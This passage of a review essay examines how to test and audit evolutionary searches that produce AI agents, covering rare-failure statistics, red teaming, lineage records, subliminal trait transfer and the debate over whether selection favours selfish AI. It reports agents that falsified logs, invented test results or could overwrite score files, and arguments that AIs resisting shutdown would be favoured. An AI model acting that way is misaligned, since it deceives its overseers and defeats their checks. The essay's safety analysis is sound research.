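Researchers have since done this in artificial life. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) saves states of Flow-Lenia, a simulated world of drifting, lifelike patterns, runs independent continuations from each state, and measures how far apart they end up. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) uses the biologists' other method, replaying a search to find the earlier events that made a later result possible.

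Apparently nobody has yet forked a search over language-model agents and compared how safe the branches are. The closest experiment is in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), which reruns the prompts that led to record-breaking programs. The same program structure recurs, though not the exact text, much as the bacteria changed the same genes by different mutations. The study also suggests that later stages of a search can be less inventive than they look. On mathematical problems, adjusting the numerical settings of an earlier program largely matched the results of the late iterations.

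Other experiments compare whole runs:

- In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models rewrote programs again and again with no selection at all. Across 120 chains with one model and 28 chains spread over seven models, the rewriting kept returning to a small number of programs.
- *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a search five times at each of three difficulty levels. On easy tasks, all five runs reached success rates of at least 97%, and on medium tasks at least 87%. On hard tasks, two runs reached 76% and 69%, while the other three stalled below 10%.
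- *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs with the same random seed and the same starting samples. By the stricter of its two scoring rules, each run solved between 58 and 64 of 120 tasks. Yet 23 tasks got different scores in different runs, because the commercial language model didn't always give the same response.

These results suggest that language-model searches are less random than biological mutation, at least before selection acts, and that repeated runs give similar results when the problem is easy. On hard problems, a single run is a poor guide to the next. Independent runs that converge on the same few programs may also share the same flaws.

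Exact replay is hard to guarantee. *Habitats* (2026), which evolves the objectives of agents, fixes the random seeds for its own code but sets none for the commercial model it calls. *AgentGA* (2026), which evolves coding solutions, leaves the search's own random choices unseeded as well. If an agent there reads a different file first, that difference carries into every later step. Sheth and colleagues conclude that it is hard to establish what caused any particular result. Forking partly avoids this problem by comparing groups of runs, so no single run has to repeat exactly.

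A developer could fork the Darwin Gödel Machine by copying its archive at iteration 40, running ten copies to iteration 80 and giving each copy's best agent the same safety tests. At the price of the cheap 2026 rerun, this would cost at most about $450. Some of the spread in the results would come from the tests themselves. If the average rate of harmful behaviour is $p$, each agent gets $n$ test prompts and the measured rates have a standard deviation of $s$, the real spread between the branches is roughly

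$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{s^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a 20% harm rate and 200 prompts, test noise alone gives a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the branches' true rates differ, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. If the measured standard deviation is 3 points, the true rates may not differ at all, and the developer can learn more about the other branches by testing one.

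Repeating the experiment from several starting points would show when a problem became likely. The agent that falsified its log was two modifications away from the starting agent. If researchers restarted the search many times from the starting agent and the same hack kept appearing, the cause would probably lie in the set-up. If the hack appeared only in restarts from the falsifying agent's immediate parent, they would have reason to examine the first modification.

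Ten branches are still a small sample. The citrate trait evolved in one population out of 12. If an unsafe trait were that rare, there would be about a 42% chance that it appeared in none of ten independent branches. Even if none of the ten were unsafe, up to about a quarter of all branches could still be (at 95% confidence). Forking a few branches can reveal large, common differences, but it can't rule out rare ones.

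### Rare failures

Müller and colleagues argue that even when people control the breeding of AI systems, evaluation of complex ones will inevitably be "phenotypic", which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. In biology, a phenotype is the traits and behaviour that an organism's genes produce. A phenotypic test of an AI system observes what the system does, because its inner workings are too complicated to read.

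The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a variant fails disastrously on 1 task in 100,000. The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent tests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n,$$

which for 1,000 tests is about 1%. A developer would therefore see a clean result 99 times out of 100. If customers then used the variant 10 million times, about 100 of those uses would end in disaster.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 tests | In 3,000 tests | In 300,000 tests | Failures expected in 10 million uses |
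|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | nearly 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 3% | 95% | 100 |

A variant that passes every test can still fail many times in wide use. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a variant with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

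These problems apply to any AI model whose workings nobody can read, but evolution makes them worse because it produces more versions to test. Giving 300,000 tests to each of the 80 variants in a Darwin Gödel Machine run would take 24 million tests. The developer could avoid most of these by testing only the variant to be released, but then an unsafe variant could become a parent during the run. A sensible compromise is to give every variant a short test and only the release candidate the long one, while the sandbox limits what can go wrong before then.

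The word "inevitably" is too strong for today's systems. When only the scaffold evolves, the changes are ordinary code that a person can read, and reading code sometimes reveals a fault that would take hundreds of thousands of tests to trigger. Müller and colleagues' argument is stronger for searches that change a model's weights or invent new kinds of network. It still has some force for code, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the underlying language model.

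The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the ones users will bring. If the failure occurs only in a situation the tests never include, no number of tests will reveal it. But if testers know which situations might cause the failure, they need far fewer tests. Suppose the failure happens in 1% of tasks that involve conflicting instructions, and such tasks make up 1 in 1,000 uses. The overall rate is again 1 in 100,000, so testers would need 300,000 randomly chosen tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but only 300 if every test involved conflicting instructions.

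### Held-out tests and retesting

A held-out test consists of tasks that played no part in the search. It can expose variants that learned the quirks of the original tasks, such as the 2026 agent that improved on its own benchmark but did slightly worse on two others. The bacteria example suggests that the held-out tasks should come from different environments, since more tasks of the same kind could miss the differences that matter. For a coding agent, these tasks might involve a project with real-looking passwords in its files or a user who changes their mind halfway through.

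Held-out tests lose their value with repeated use. Suppose 20 variants each behave harmfully 5% of the time, and the developer gives each one 100 held-out tests, then releases the one with the lowest measured harm rate. About 53% of the time, that variant will show a harm rate of 1% or less by luck alone. The developer should therefore test the chosen variant again on fresh tasks before believing the figure.

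Testers should also run the variant themselves and not rely on scores it has saved. The search in *AgentGA* never reruns a solution. It reads the score from a file that remains writable, and it doesn't fingerprint that file to detect changes. If held-out tests were scored the same way, a variant could get perfect scores without solving any task.

Retesting covers changes that happen after the first test. It works best if the tester compares each variant with the original, task by task. A variant that newly passes 15 of 100 safety tests and newly fails 5 has a better average than the original, but those 5 failures may be the ones that matter. Evaluators often skip this comparison. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, compares itself with three existing benchmarks and protocols in its field, none of which scores an updated system against the version it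 started from or counts the cases that got worse.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues discuss how to test AI systems that keep learning after release. They say that developers would ideally test after every change, but that this is infeasible when each user's copy changes often and in its own way. They propose testing the paths a system can take. Evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories in a sandbox, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and test its abilities and tendencies. They could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. The same design would suit an evolutionary search, with branches of the search in place of copies.

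Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss some dangers. If tiny differences in a system's history grow quickly, sandbox results won't predict what happens after release. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, with only a rare sequence of inputs leading to the dangerous one. Evaluators can prove that either problem exists with a single example, but they can't rule it out with any number of good results. A system might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw these possibilities from the theory of dynamical systems, and nobody knows how often they arise in practice. Meanwhile, they recommend designing systems to stop adapting once forecasts become unreliable, and to pause or roll back when a monitor can no longer track them.

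### Automatic interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a system's behaviour from its inner workings, which in principle would let testers find a rare failure before it happens. Ecoffet and colleagues note that common methods, such as finding which inputs activate a given neuron, often need manual analysis and suit only particular kinds of network. An AI-generating algorithm might invent a new kind. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to reverse-engineer the brain, and if a search kept inventing strange architectures, researchers would not have time to study each one that way.

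Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want methods that automatically work out how an unfamiliar design functions. They admit that the problem is hard to state precisely enough for machine learning to solve, and suggest starting by applying existing methods to agents produced by current searches. Hughes and colleagues see some hope in language models that write explanations of individual neurons. But they add that to keep up with an open-ended system, an explainer would have to be able to explain anything, which is very demanding.

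The need for automatic interpretability is limited for now, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors evolve readable code around ordinary language models, and a developer can use whatever interpretability methods exist for those models. The need becomes urgent if a search starts to change architectures or learning methods.

The main danger is an explanation that is convincing but wrong. Sheth and colleagues suggest having systems produce reasoning in plain language for overseers to check, but an agent's own account can be false, like the test results that the Darwin Gödel Machine's model invented. It is better to check whether an explanation helps people predict behaviour. Testers could give the explanation to only one of two groups of reviewers, then ask both groups to predict how the variant will respond to new inputs. If the group with the explanation does no better, the explanation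 is useless for safety. Even a useful explanation may cover typical behaviour but omit the circuit that matters in a rare case.

### Using open-ended search to find failures

Testers can also use open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that uses evolutionary search to generate prompts that make a language model misbehave. Hughes and colleagues describe how, in this kind of search, a language model can vary the prompts and a model can also judge how good and how different the results are. Rewarding difference matters because testers want to know how many separate weaknesses there are, and a search for the single most effective attack may produce many versions of the same one.

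Copies of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, play Go far better than any human. Yet Hughes and colleagues report that an adversarial search, which looks for ways to make a system fail, found strategies that beat these programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play training had left a large gap that ordinary strong opponents didn't expose. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system can keep producing novel and learnable results without covering the whole problem.

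Sheth and colleagues want red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) to target the entire open-ended process as well as its finished products. A tester might vary the starting agent, the tasks or the point at which the evaluator breaks down, and look for conditions that lead the search to produce unsafe variants. Each attempt requires a complete run of the search. At $45 a run, a thousand attempts would cost about $45,000. A large developer could easily afford that for a small research system, but might not be able to afford as many runs for a frontier model.

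A search for failures also has limits. It may find cases that its judge scores wrongly, as the evolutionary prompt search described earlier did, so people should check a sample of its results. It also can't estimate how often failures happen in normal use, because it looks for them on purpose. Two hundred successful attacks might all involve situations that no user will ever meet, and a search may find nothing only because it was too weak. The developer still needs random tests to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

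If the developer fixes failures by retraining a variant on the attacks that worked, or by rejecting variants that fail against them, those attacks become part of the selection pressure. Passing them is then weak evidence that a variant will resist attacks the search did not find. To learn whether a repair worked more broadly, the developer needs to run a new search, preferably with a different model proposing the attacks and a different one judging them.

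## Recording and auditing lines of descent

When a test shows that a variant is unsafe, the developer needs records of descent to find out where the problem came from and which other variants share it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which links each variant to its parent, is a good start. But even a complete archive records only what happened, which may not be enough to identify the cause of a failure.

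### Why an archive doesn't explain a failure

Edits are hard to audit separately because they build on one another. In the earlier example, one edit lets an agent install software and a later edit removes the step where it asks for confirmation. Undoing either edit stops the agent from installing software without permission, so each looks like the whole cause to an auditor who tests them one at a time, although neither was enough by itself. Undoing an early edit may also break later code that depends on it, in which case the variant passes the safety test only because it no longer works.

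Repeating the history may not settle the matter either. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a language model to favour owls, using the same recipe but different random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test reply. But when the researchers asked them to continue lists of numbers, the share of answers in the right format ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across the copies. An auditor who reran the training once could get a model with the same test score but very different behaviour on other tasks.

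A variant can also inherit from other variants in ways that its code doesn't show. It may receive another variant's memories or train on data that another variant wrote. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's outputs, and in merging, a developer combines the weights of several models. A record that lists only the parent's code would omit all of these.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of the 435 works it covered dealt with provenance, meaning records of where something came from. Most of these offered static logs, which might show that an agent saved a skill on Tuesday but not which memories the agent based the skill on or what it later built on the skill. A developer needs that information to remove a bad memory and everything built on it.

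### What to record

Gong and colleagues want every accepted change linked to its source, the test evidence for it, whoever verified it, any change in permissions, and whatever later depends on it. In practice, a developer could keep six entries for each change:

| Entry | What it should contain | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Every variant or model that supplied code, weights or training signals | Where a flaw could have come from |
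| Source data | Memories, task logs and training examples, with the model that generated them | Whether a flaw could have come through data |
| Test evidence | Scores, the tasks, and the version of the evaluator | Whether the tests could have caught the flaw |
| Approval | The person or system that accepted the change | Who should review similar decisions |
| Permissions | Access the variant gained or lost | How much harm the variant could do |
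| Later uses | Descendants, datasets and products that used the variant | What needs retesting |

The last entry is the easiest to neglect because someone has to update it whenever another project reuses the variant or its output.

Rana and Singh say lineage records should cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. Reward models matter because a new one can change which variants survive without directly changing any of them. Deployment settings should be recorded because a variant that is harmless in a sandbox may be dangerous when it has a user's password.

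The records should also include rejected candidates. Without them, a developer can't calculate whether selection favours risky changes, or find out what a corrected evaluator would have chosen from the same pool. Rejected candidates also show how often a problem arises. If one variant in the archive falsifies its logs, the cause might be a single unlucky edit, but if 30 rejected candidates do the same, the set-up keeps producing the behaviour and deleting the accepted variant won't stop it. Rejected code takes up little storage, though the full weights of every rejected model could take up a lot. The agents shouldn't be able to read these records, since they may contain many working exploits.

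The agents shouldn't be able to edit the records, because one Darwin Gödel Machine variant got its perfect score by altering a log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes software that logs any change an agent makes to its own rules, so an auditor could replay a run as it was before the change. The paper doesn't test this on a self-improving agent.

### How complete public records are

Many projects start from a model that someone else has published, so their lineages begin outside the laboratory. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One tree began with an IBM language model and grew to 147 models over five generations.

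About 67% of all the models had a model card, the document that describes a model's use and limits. Models with known relatives nearly always had one, but a child model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

Records of training data are worse. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied 152,246 Hugging Face models: those with at least one "like", and their ancestors. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to a named training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed by an ancestor. The models left out of the sample, which had no likes, probably have even poorer records.

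Researchers can fill some gaps by inference. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse were empty. They trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. This gives a much better record of reuse on the site, but auditors can't learn what data went into a model from a guess that it was fine-tuned.

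Inferring a model's lineage from its outputs is harder. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the outputs of 18 image models whose family tree was known. Models closer on the tree tended to have more similar outputs, but the correlation was only 0.46. A developer who starts a search from a poorly documented model may therefore never be able to complete that model's lineage, and should record the missing part as unknown.

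### Four units of audit

Gong and colleagues divide an audit into four units, because evidence about one doesn't settle questions about another.

| Unit | What the auditor examines | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| State | One version of the system | Rate of harmful actions |
| Update | Two consecutive versions | Change in that rate |
| Trajectory | A sequence of versions over time | Peak risk, time to first failure, time taken to recover |
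| Lineage | A variant and everything derived from it | Reach, depth and delay |

For an update, the auditor tests both versions with the same reference evaluator $J^\star$ in the same environment $E^\star$:

$$\Delta r = r(S_{t+1}; J^\star, E^\star) - r(S_t; J^\star, E^\star).$$

A positive result means that measured risk went up. It doesn't prove that the update was responsible, since a small difference could be chance.

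Comparing neighbouring versions can also miss lasting damage. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested agents after every 20 steps of learning from their own experience. The success rate of attacks rose sharply and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. An auditor who compared only neighbouring versions after the rate levelled off would have found almost no change, even though the agents were much less safe than when they began.

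An auditor comparing versions along a line of descent has to separate the rate of failure from the number of failures. Suppose an early version causes 10 incidents in 1,000 tasks and a later one causes 40 in 5,000. Incidents have quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. The rise in incidents still matters to the people harmed, but the rate shows whether the system itself got worse.

### Auditing a small family tree

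For lineages, Gong and colleagues define *reach* as the number of affected descendants, *depth* as how far an observed effect extends along lines of descent, and *delay* as the time until someone first detects it. Suppose testers find a flaw in variant A, which has eight descendants:

| Variant | Parent | Generations from A | Test for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1 | Affected |
| C | A | 1 | Unaffected |
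| D | B | 2 | Unaffected |
| E | B | 2 | Not tested |
| F | C | 2 | Not tested |
| G | D | 3 | Not tested |
| H | E | 3 | Affected |
| I | F | 3 | Unavailable: files deleted |

The observed reach is 2, because only B and H have tested positive. The observed depth is 3, along the line from A through B and E to H. If A joined the archive at iteration 10 and testers first found the flaw in a descendant at iteration 40, the delay is 30 iterations. This delay depends on when testers found the flaw, which B may have had since it was made.

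If the four test results are right, the true reach could be anything from 2 to 6, because E, F, G and I have not been tested. Finding the flaw in half of the tested variants doesn't show that about four of the eight have it, because the testers may have picked B and H after users complained about them.

The tree also invites guesses about particular variants. E sits between two affected variants, so it probably carries the flaw, but H could have acquired the same flaw independently. F and G have parents that passed, so they look safe, but they may have picked up the flaw through shared memories or training data. Their parents' results could also be wrong. Suppose the test catches the flaw in 80% of affected variants and never raises a false alarm, and that D had an even chance of being affected before its test. After a pass, the chance that D is affected is still

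$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Even the positive result for H doesn't prove that the flaw came from A. If the evaluator rewards this flaw, separate lines may evolve it independently. To test this, the developer could remove the flaw from a copy of A and repeat the later changes several times. If the flaw keeps appearing in the new versions of H, inheritance from A isn't needed to explain it.

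Real lineages are often more complicated than this one. If H had also trained on B's outputs, there would be a two-step route and a three-step route from A to H. Gong and colleagues' definition of depth doesn't specify which to count, so the developer should state the rule it uses to choose.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The best-known evidence for hidden inheritance is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait or broke the format, which removed 23% to 38% of the data in the number experiments. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. The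 effect also appeared when the data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment on smaller public models and extended it to preferences for people. In their most striking case, a control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%. They also trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It did barely better than guessing, so a reviewer reading the data would have had little chance of spotting the difference.

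But the effect was uneven. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became *less* likely to name those animals. Ministral, one of the three models tested, showed almost no effect.

In experiments by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, subliminal learning appeared when they trained a small adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A student that had learned to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of its replies under the prompt used in training and in 13% with no prompt, against a baseline of 9%. The adapter explanation may not cover Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results, because those came from OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains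 models.

Another apparent limit, which does not hold for every kind of data, is that teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not pass through numbers between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports transfer between different models when researchers deliberately selected examples from preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. Even where the limit holds, it offers little protection in an evolutionary search, because the variants usually share a base model.

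Vo and colleagues tested a longer line of descent. They trained three teacher models to favor owls and started a chain of ten students from each, training every student only on numbers generated by the previous model. The students mentioned owls in 55.6% of test replies in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, an average relative drop of about a tenth per generation. The unmodified base model mentioned owls in none of 300 replies. Two of the three teachers were chosen because most of their data survived the filter, so these figures don't describe a typical teacher.

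The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls when the researchers removed the system prompt, but an internal measurement still detected the teachers' influence on every test question. When the researchers added each student's internal shift to the untouched base model at the strongest dose, still without the prompt, that model mentioned owls in 19% of its replies on average (7% to 35%, depending on the student). Passing a behavioural test therefore can't show that a trait has gone. The internal measurement isn't a general solution, because it required teachers already known to have the trait.

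Hidden traits don't necessarily grow stronger over generations. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained series of models on their predecessors' outputs and found that traits mostly faded or held steady. Traits grew reliably when a single model was repeatedly trained to prefer its own outputs, but this growth disappeared when each round started from a fresh copy. A lineage record should therefore include whether each generation started from its parent's weights or from the original base model. None of the experiments selected among the trained models, so they don't show what would happen to a hidden trait that also raised a variant's score.

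For some traits, the lineage record may be the only usable evidence. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, argues that the right audit depends on which part of the model carries the trait. A scan for unusually likely words can reveal a preference for a particular word, but four different audits missed sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The student model acquired about 63% of the teacher model's effect even though Madl hid the words that express agreement or correction from the student's training. In such cases, Madl recommends controlling the choice of teacher and the training process, because checks on the finished model fail.

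### Removing the source and freezing a copy

A record shows how a trait *could* have travelled. To find out whether it has taken hold, Gong and colleagues propose a source-removal test:

1. Save a baseline copy of the system and let it adapt normally for a while.
2. Introduce a controlled cause, such as misleading feedback, and let later updates absorb its effects.
3. Remove the cause but keep the evolved system.
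4. Test for the unwanted behaviour before repairing anything.
5. Repair the system or roll it back, let it resume adapting, and check whether the behaviour returns.

The tester has to make sure that the system isn't exposed to the source of the harmful behavior again by another route. It also helps to run a matched copy that is never exposed to it. Suppose the unexposed copy behaves harmfully 2% of the time, while the exposed system does so 20% of the time before the source is removed and 14% afterwards. The source added 18 percentage points, and 12 of them remain after its removal, so two thirds of the effect no longer depends on the source being present.

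*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) applied a similar test to information in agents' memories. The researchers deleted the original record, then tried to recover the information by asking the agent one direct question. They succeeded in 68% of cases when the agent had a hierarchical memory, but never when it had a simpler, flat memory. They also recovered nothing in 200 matched cases where the agent had never received the information. The experiment did not measure unsafe behaviour, but a stored instruction could presumably survive deletion in the same way.

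OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental, less controlled example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. Training on the models' own outputs probably helped it spread.

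OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign. Goblin mentions then fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many of the creature words, so this isn't a clean test of whether removing the source removes the flaw. It does show the risk of delay, since the next generation had inherited the flaw before anyone could explain it.

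Comparing a system with a frozen copy of itself, introduced earlier to measure what a search contributes, can also show whether continued change makes the system less safe. Gong and colleagues distinguish two versions of this comparison. In the first, both copies receive the same series of tasks, so the difference between them comes from the updates. In the second, each copy interacts freely with its surroundings, so the difference also includes the new situations that the updated copy's changed behaviour brings about. The second version is closer to real use, but it makes the cause of the difference harder to isolate.

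*SEABench* (2026) compared evolved agents with unevolved ones. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unevolved agents, but they also had more safety failures, with 1,105 in 3,435 attempts (32%) compared with 833 (24%). The benchmark uses a stress test built to uncover histories that lead to failure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the agents would fail in ordinary use.

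### Repair

When testers find a flaw in a variant, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, advises developers to quarantine the variant and save its lineage before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence they need to trace the problem. The survey also points out that a repair covers only the known descendants.

In the family tree above, deleting A would not affect B or H. The developer should quarantine A, B and H, and also E, F and G until they have passed testing. Variant I no longer exists, but the developer should also quarantine any data it produced. E, F and G would need about 9,000 clean tests in all, based on the 3,000 per variant calculated earlier for a failure limit of 0.1%. C and D can stay in use if the developer accepts the chance that their tests were wrong.

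Rolling the whole archive back to the point before A is simpler and catches more hidden routes, but it discards 30 iterations, including C, D and unrelated lines that never had the flaw. Those iterations would cost about $8,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's 2025 prices, though the 2026 rerun was so cheap that computing may no longer be the main expense. A new run also may not find the same good variants again, which is a greater loss than the money.

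Undoing one change while keeping later ones is hard. If an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, its new settings contain only the 60, and nobody can restore the old value unless it was saved. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write changes to a simulated agent's software, along with instructions for reversing them. Of 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) failed the reversal test, and ordinary attempts at repair fixed none of those, mainly because the available undo commands didn't cover things like files and background processes. With a richer set of commands, a solver that could see the full earlier state made 191 of the 197 reversible. A developer should therefore test the undo procedure before accepting a change, while the old state still exists.

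Restoring old code can't undo some consequences outside the software. It doesn't recall an email an agent has sent, and Gong and colleagues note that restoring a power grid's old controller can't by itself stop a blackout that has begun to spread. After any repair, the developer also has to let the system adapt again and keep testing, because the search will probably rediscover the flaw if the evaluator still rewards it.

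### Whether laboratory lineages are easier to audit than ordinary training

A recorded search over scaffolds should be easier to audit than ordinary training. Each change is a piece of readable code with a known parent, and a developer can restart the search from any saved variant with that change removed. Ordinary training alters billions of numbers in many small steps, and a person can't read what any single step means. Developers can also restart training from saved intermediate versions of a model, but each trial takes far more compute than rerunning a small coding agent.

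Ordinary training can sometimes be audited, however. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing the scores each reward gave to outputs with and without creature words. This worked because the habit had an obvious word to search for and OpenAI had kept the relevant outputs and scores. A subtler trait, such as a slight tendency to agree with users, would have been much harder to trace.

The advantage of a scaffold search is limited because its archive begins with a finished language model. If that model already had a flaw, every variant may show it, and the archive will contain no change that introduced it. The advantage shrinks further once a search retrains its models on the variants' outputs or merges their weights. The auditor then faces all the difficulties of ordinary training, multiplied by the number of variants and the routes between them. Developers who want auditable lineages should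 probably keep the model fixed for as long as they can and treat the first retraining step as a change that needs a new safety plan.

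## Whether human selection keeps evolving AI under control

The safeguards described so far, such as quarantining a variant, repairing an evaluator or restarting from an old archive, all work only while people control which variants get copied. Some researchers argue that competition will weaken this control until evolution favours AI systems that act against human interests. Others reply that people have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, and that AI development is more like breeding than like evolution in the wild.

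### The argument that evolution favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the best-known version of the worry. It has two premises:

- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

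The first premise relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which match the variation, inheritance and selection described earlier. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three because users adapt agents to different jobs, developers reuse architectures and data even when they train a model from scratch, and competitors imitate whatever succeeds. Web browsers already evolve in this way. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

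To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines one company whose agent must never break the law and another whose agent need only avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better and help its owner gain on competitors. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to outlast those that are easy to switch off. Animals sometimes help each other because they are related or expect favours in return. In lecture slides of the same title, Hendrycks argues that neither reason would protect people, because advanced AIs would have little in common with us and would eventually gain nothing by trading with us.

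Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes evolution without referring to biology. If copies are exact, it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies a system leaves and bars mark averages. Suppose half of all AI systems are selfish ($z=1$) and half are not ($z=0$). If each selfish system leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, the selfish share rises from 50% to 75%. If buyers prefer the unselfish systems by the same margin, it falls to 25%. The equation covers both cases equally well, so meeting Lewontin's conditions establishes that selection occurs but not which traits it favours. An early response, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked for a formal model in place of verbal argument, and this gap is where one would help most.

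Hendrycks defines a selfish agent by its behaviour, as one that spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever it intends. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Under this definition, selfish AI is close to certain, because almost any successful product spreads at something else's expense. But that doesn't mean AIs will deceive people or resist being switched off, which are the traits that would threaten human control.

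### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that poodle breeding meets them too. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the result.

To make the distinction, they borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the textbook cases in three main ways:

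| | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often planned, sometimes with large leaps |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | No one chooses | People choose, using criteria they care about |

The more people direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfish traits that blind selection produces. Boudry and Friederich consider selection the most important of these differences.

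Hendrycks also treats this as a matter of degree but uses a different scale. In the slides, the strength of evolution depends on how much competition and variation exist and how quickly systems adapt. If AI products compete fiercely but people design and choose them deliberately, the market could score high on Hendrycks's scale and low on Godfrey-Smith's.

Darwinian spaces measure how closely a process resembles biological evolution, not how dangerous it is. Boudry and Friederich say natural selection has less effect when developers borrow ideas across lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* discusses this kind of borrowing as a source of danger. Bacteria can copy resistance genes from very different bacteria without waiting for the right mutation, and an AI might similarly find and add code that helps it survive. Directed variation can be dangerous too, since a language model proposed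 the edits behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's falsified log. Of the three differences in the table, only human control of selection is clearly reassuring.

### Domestication

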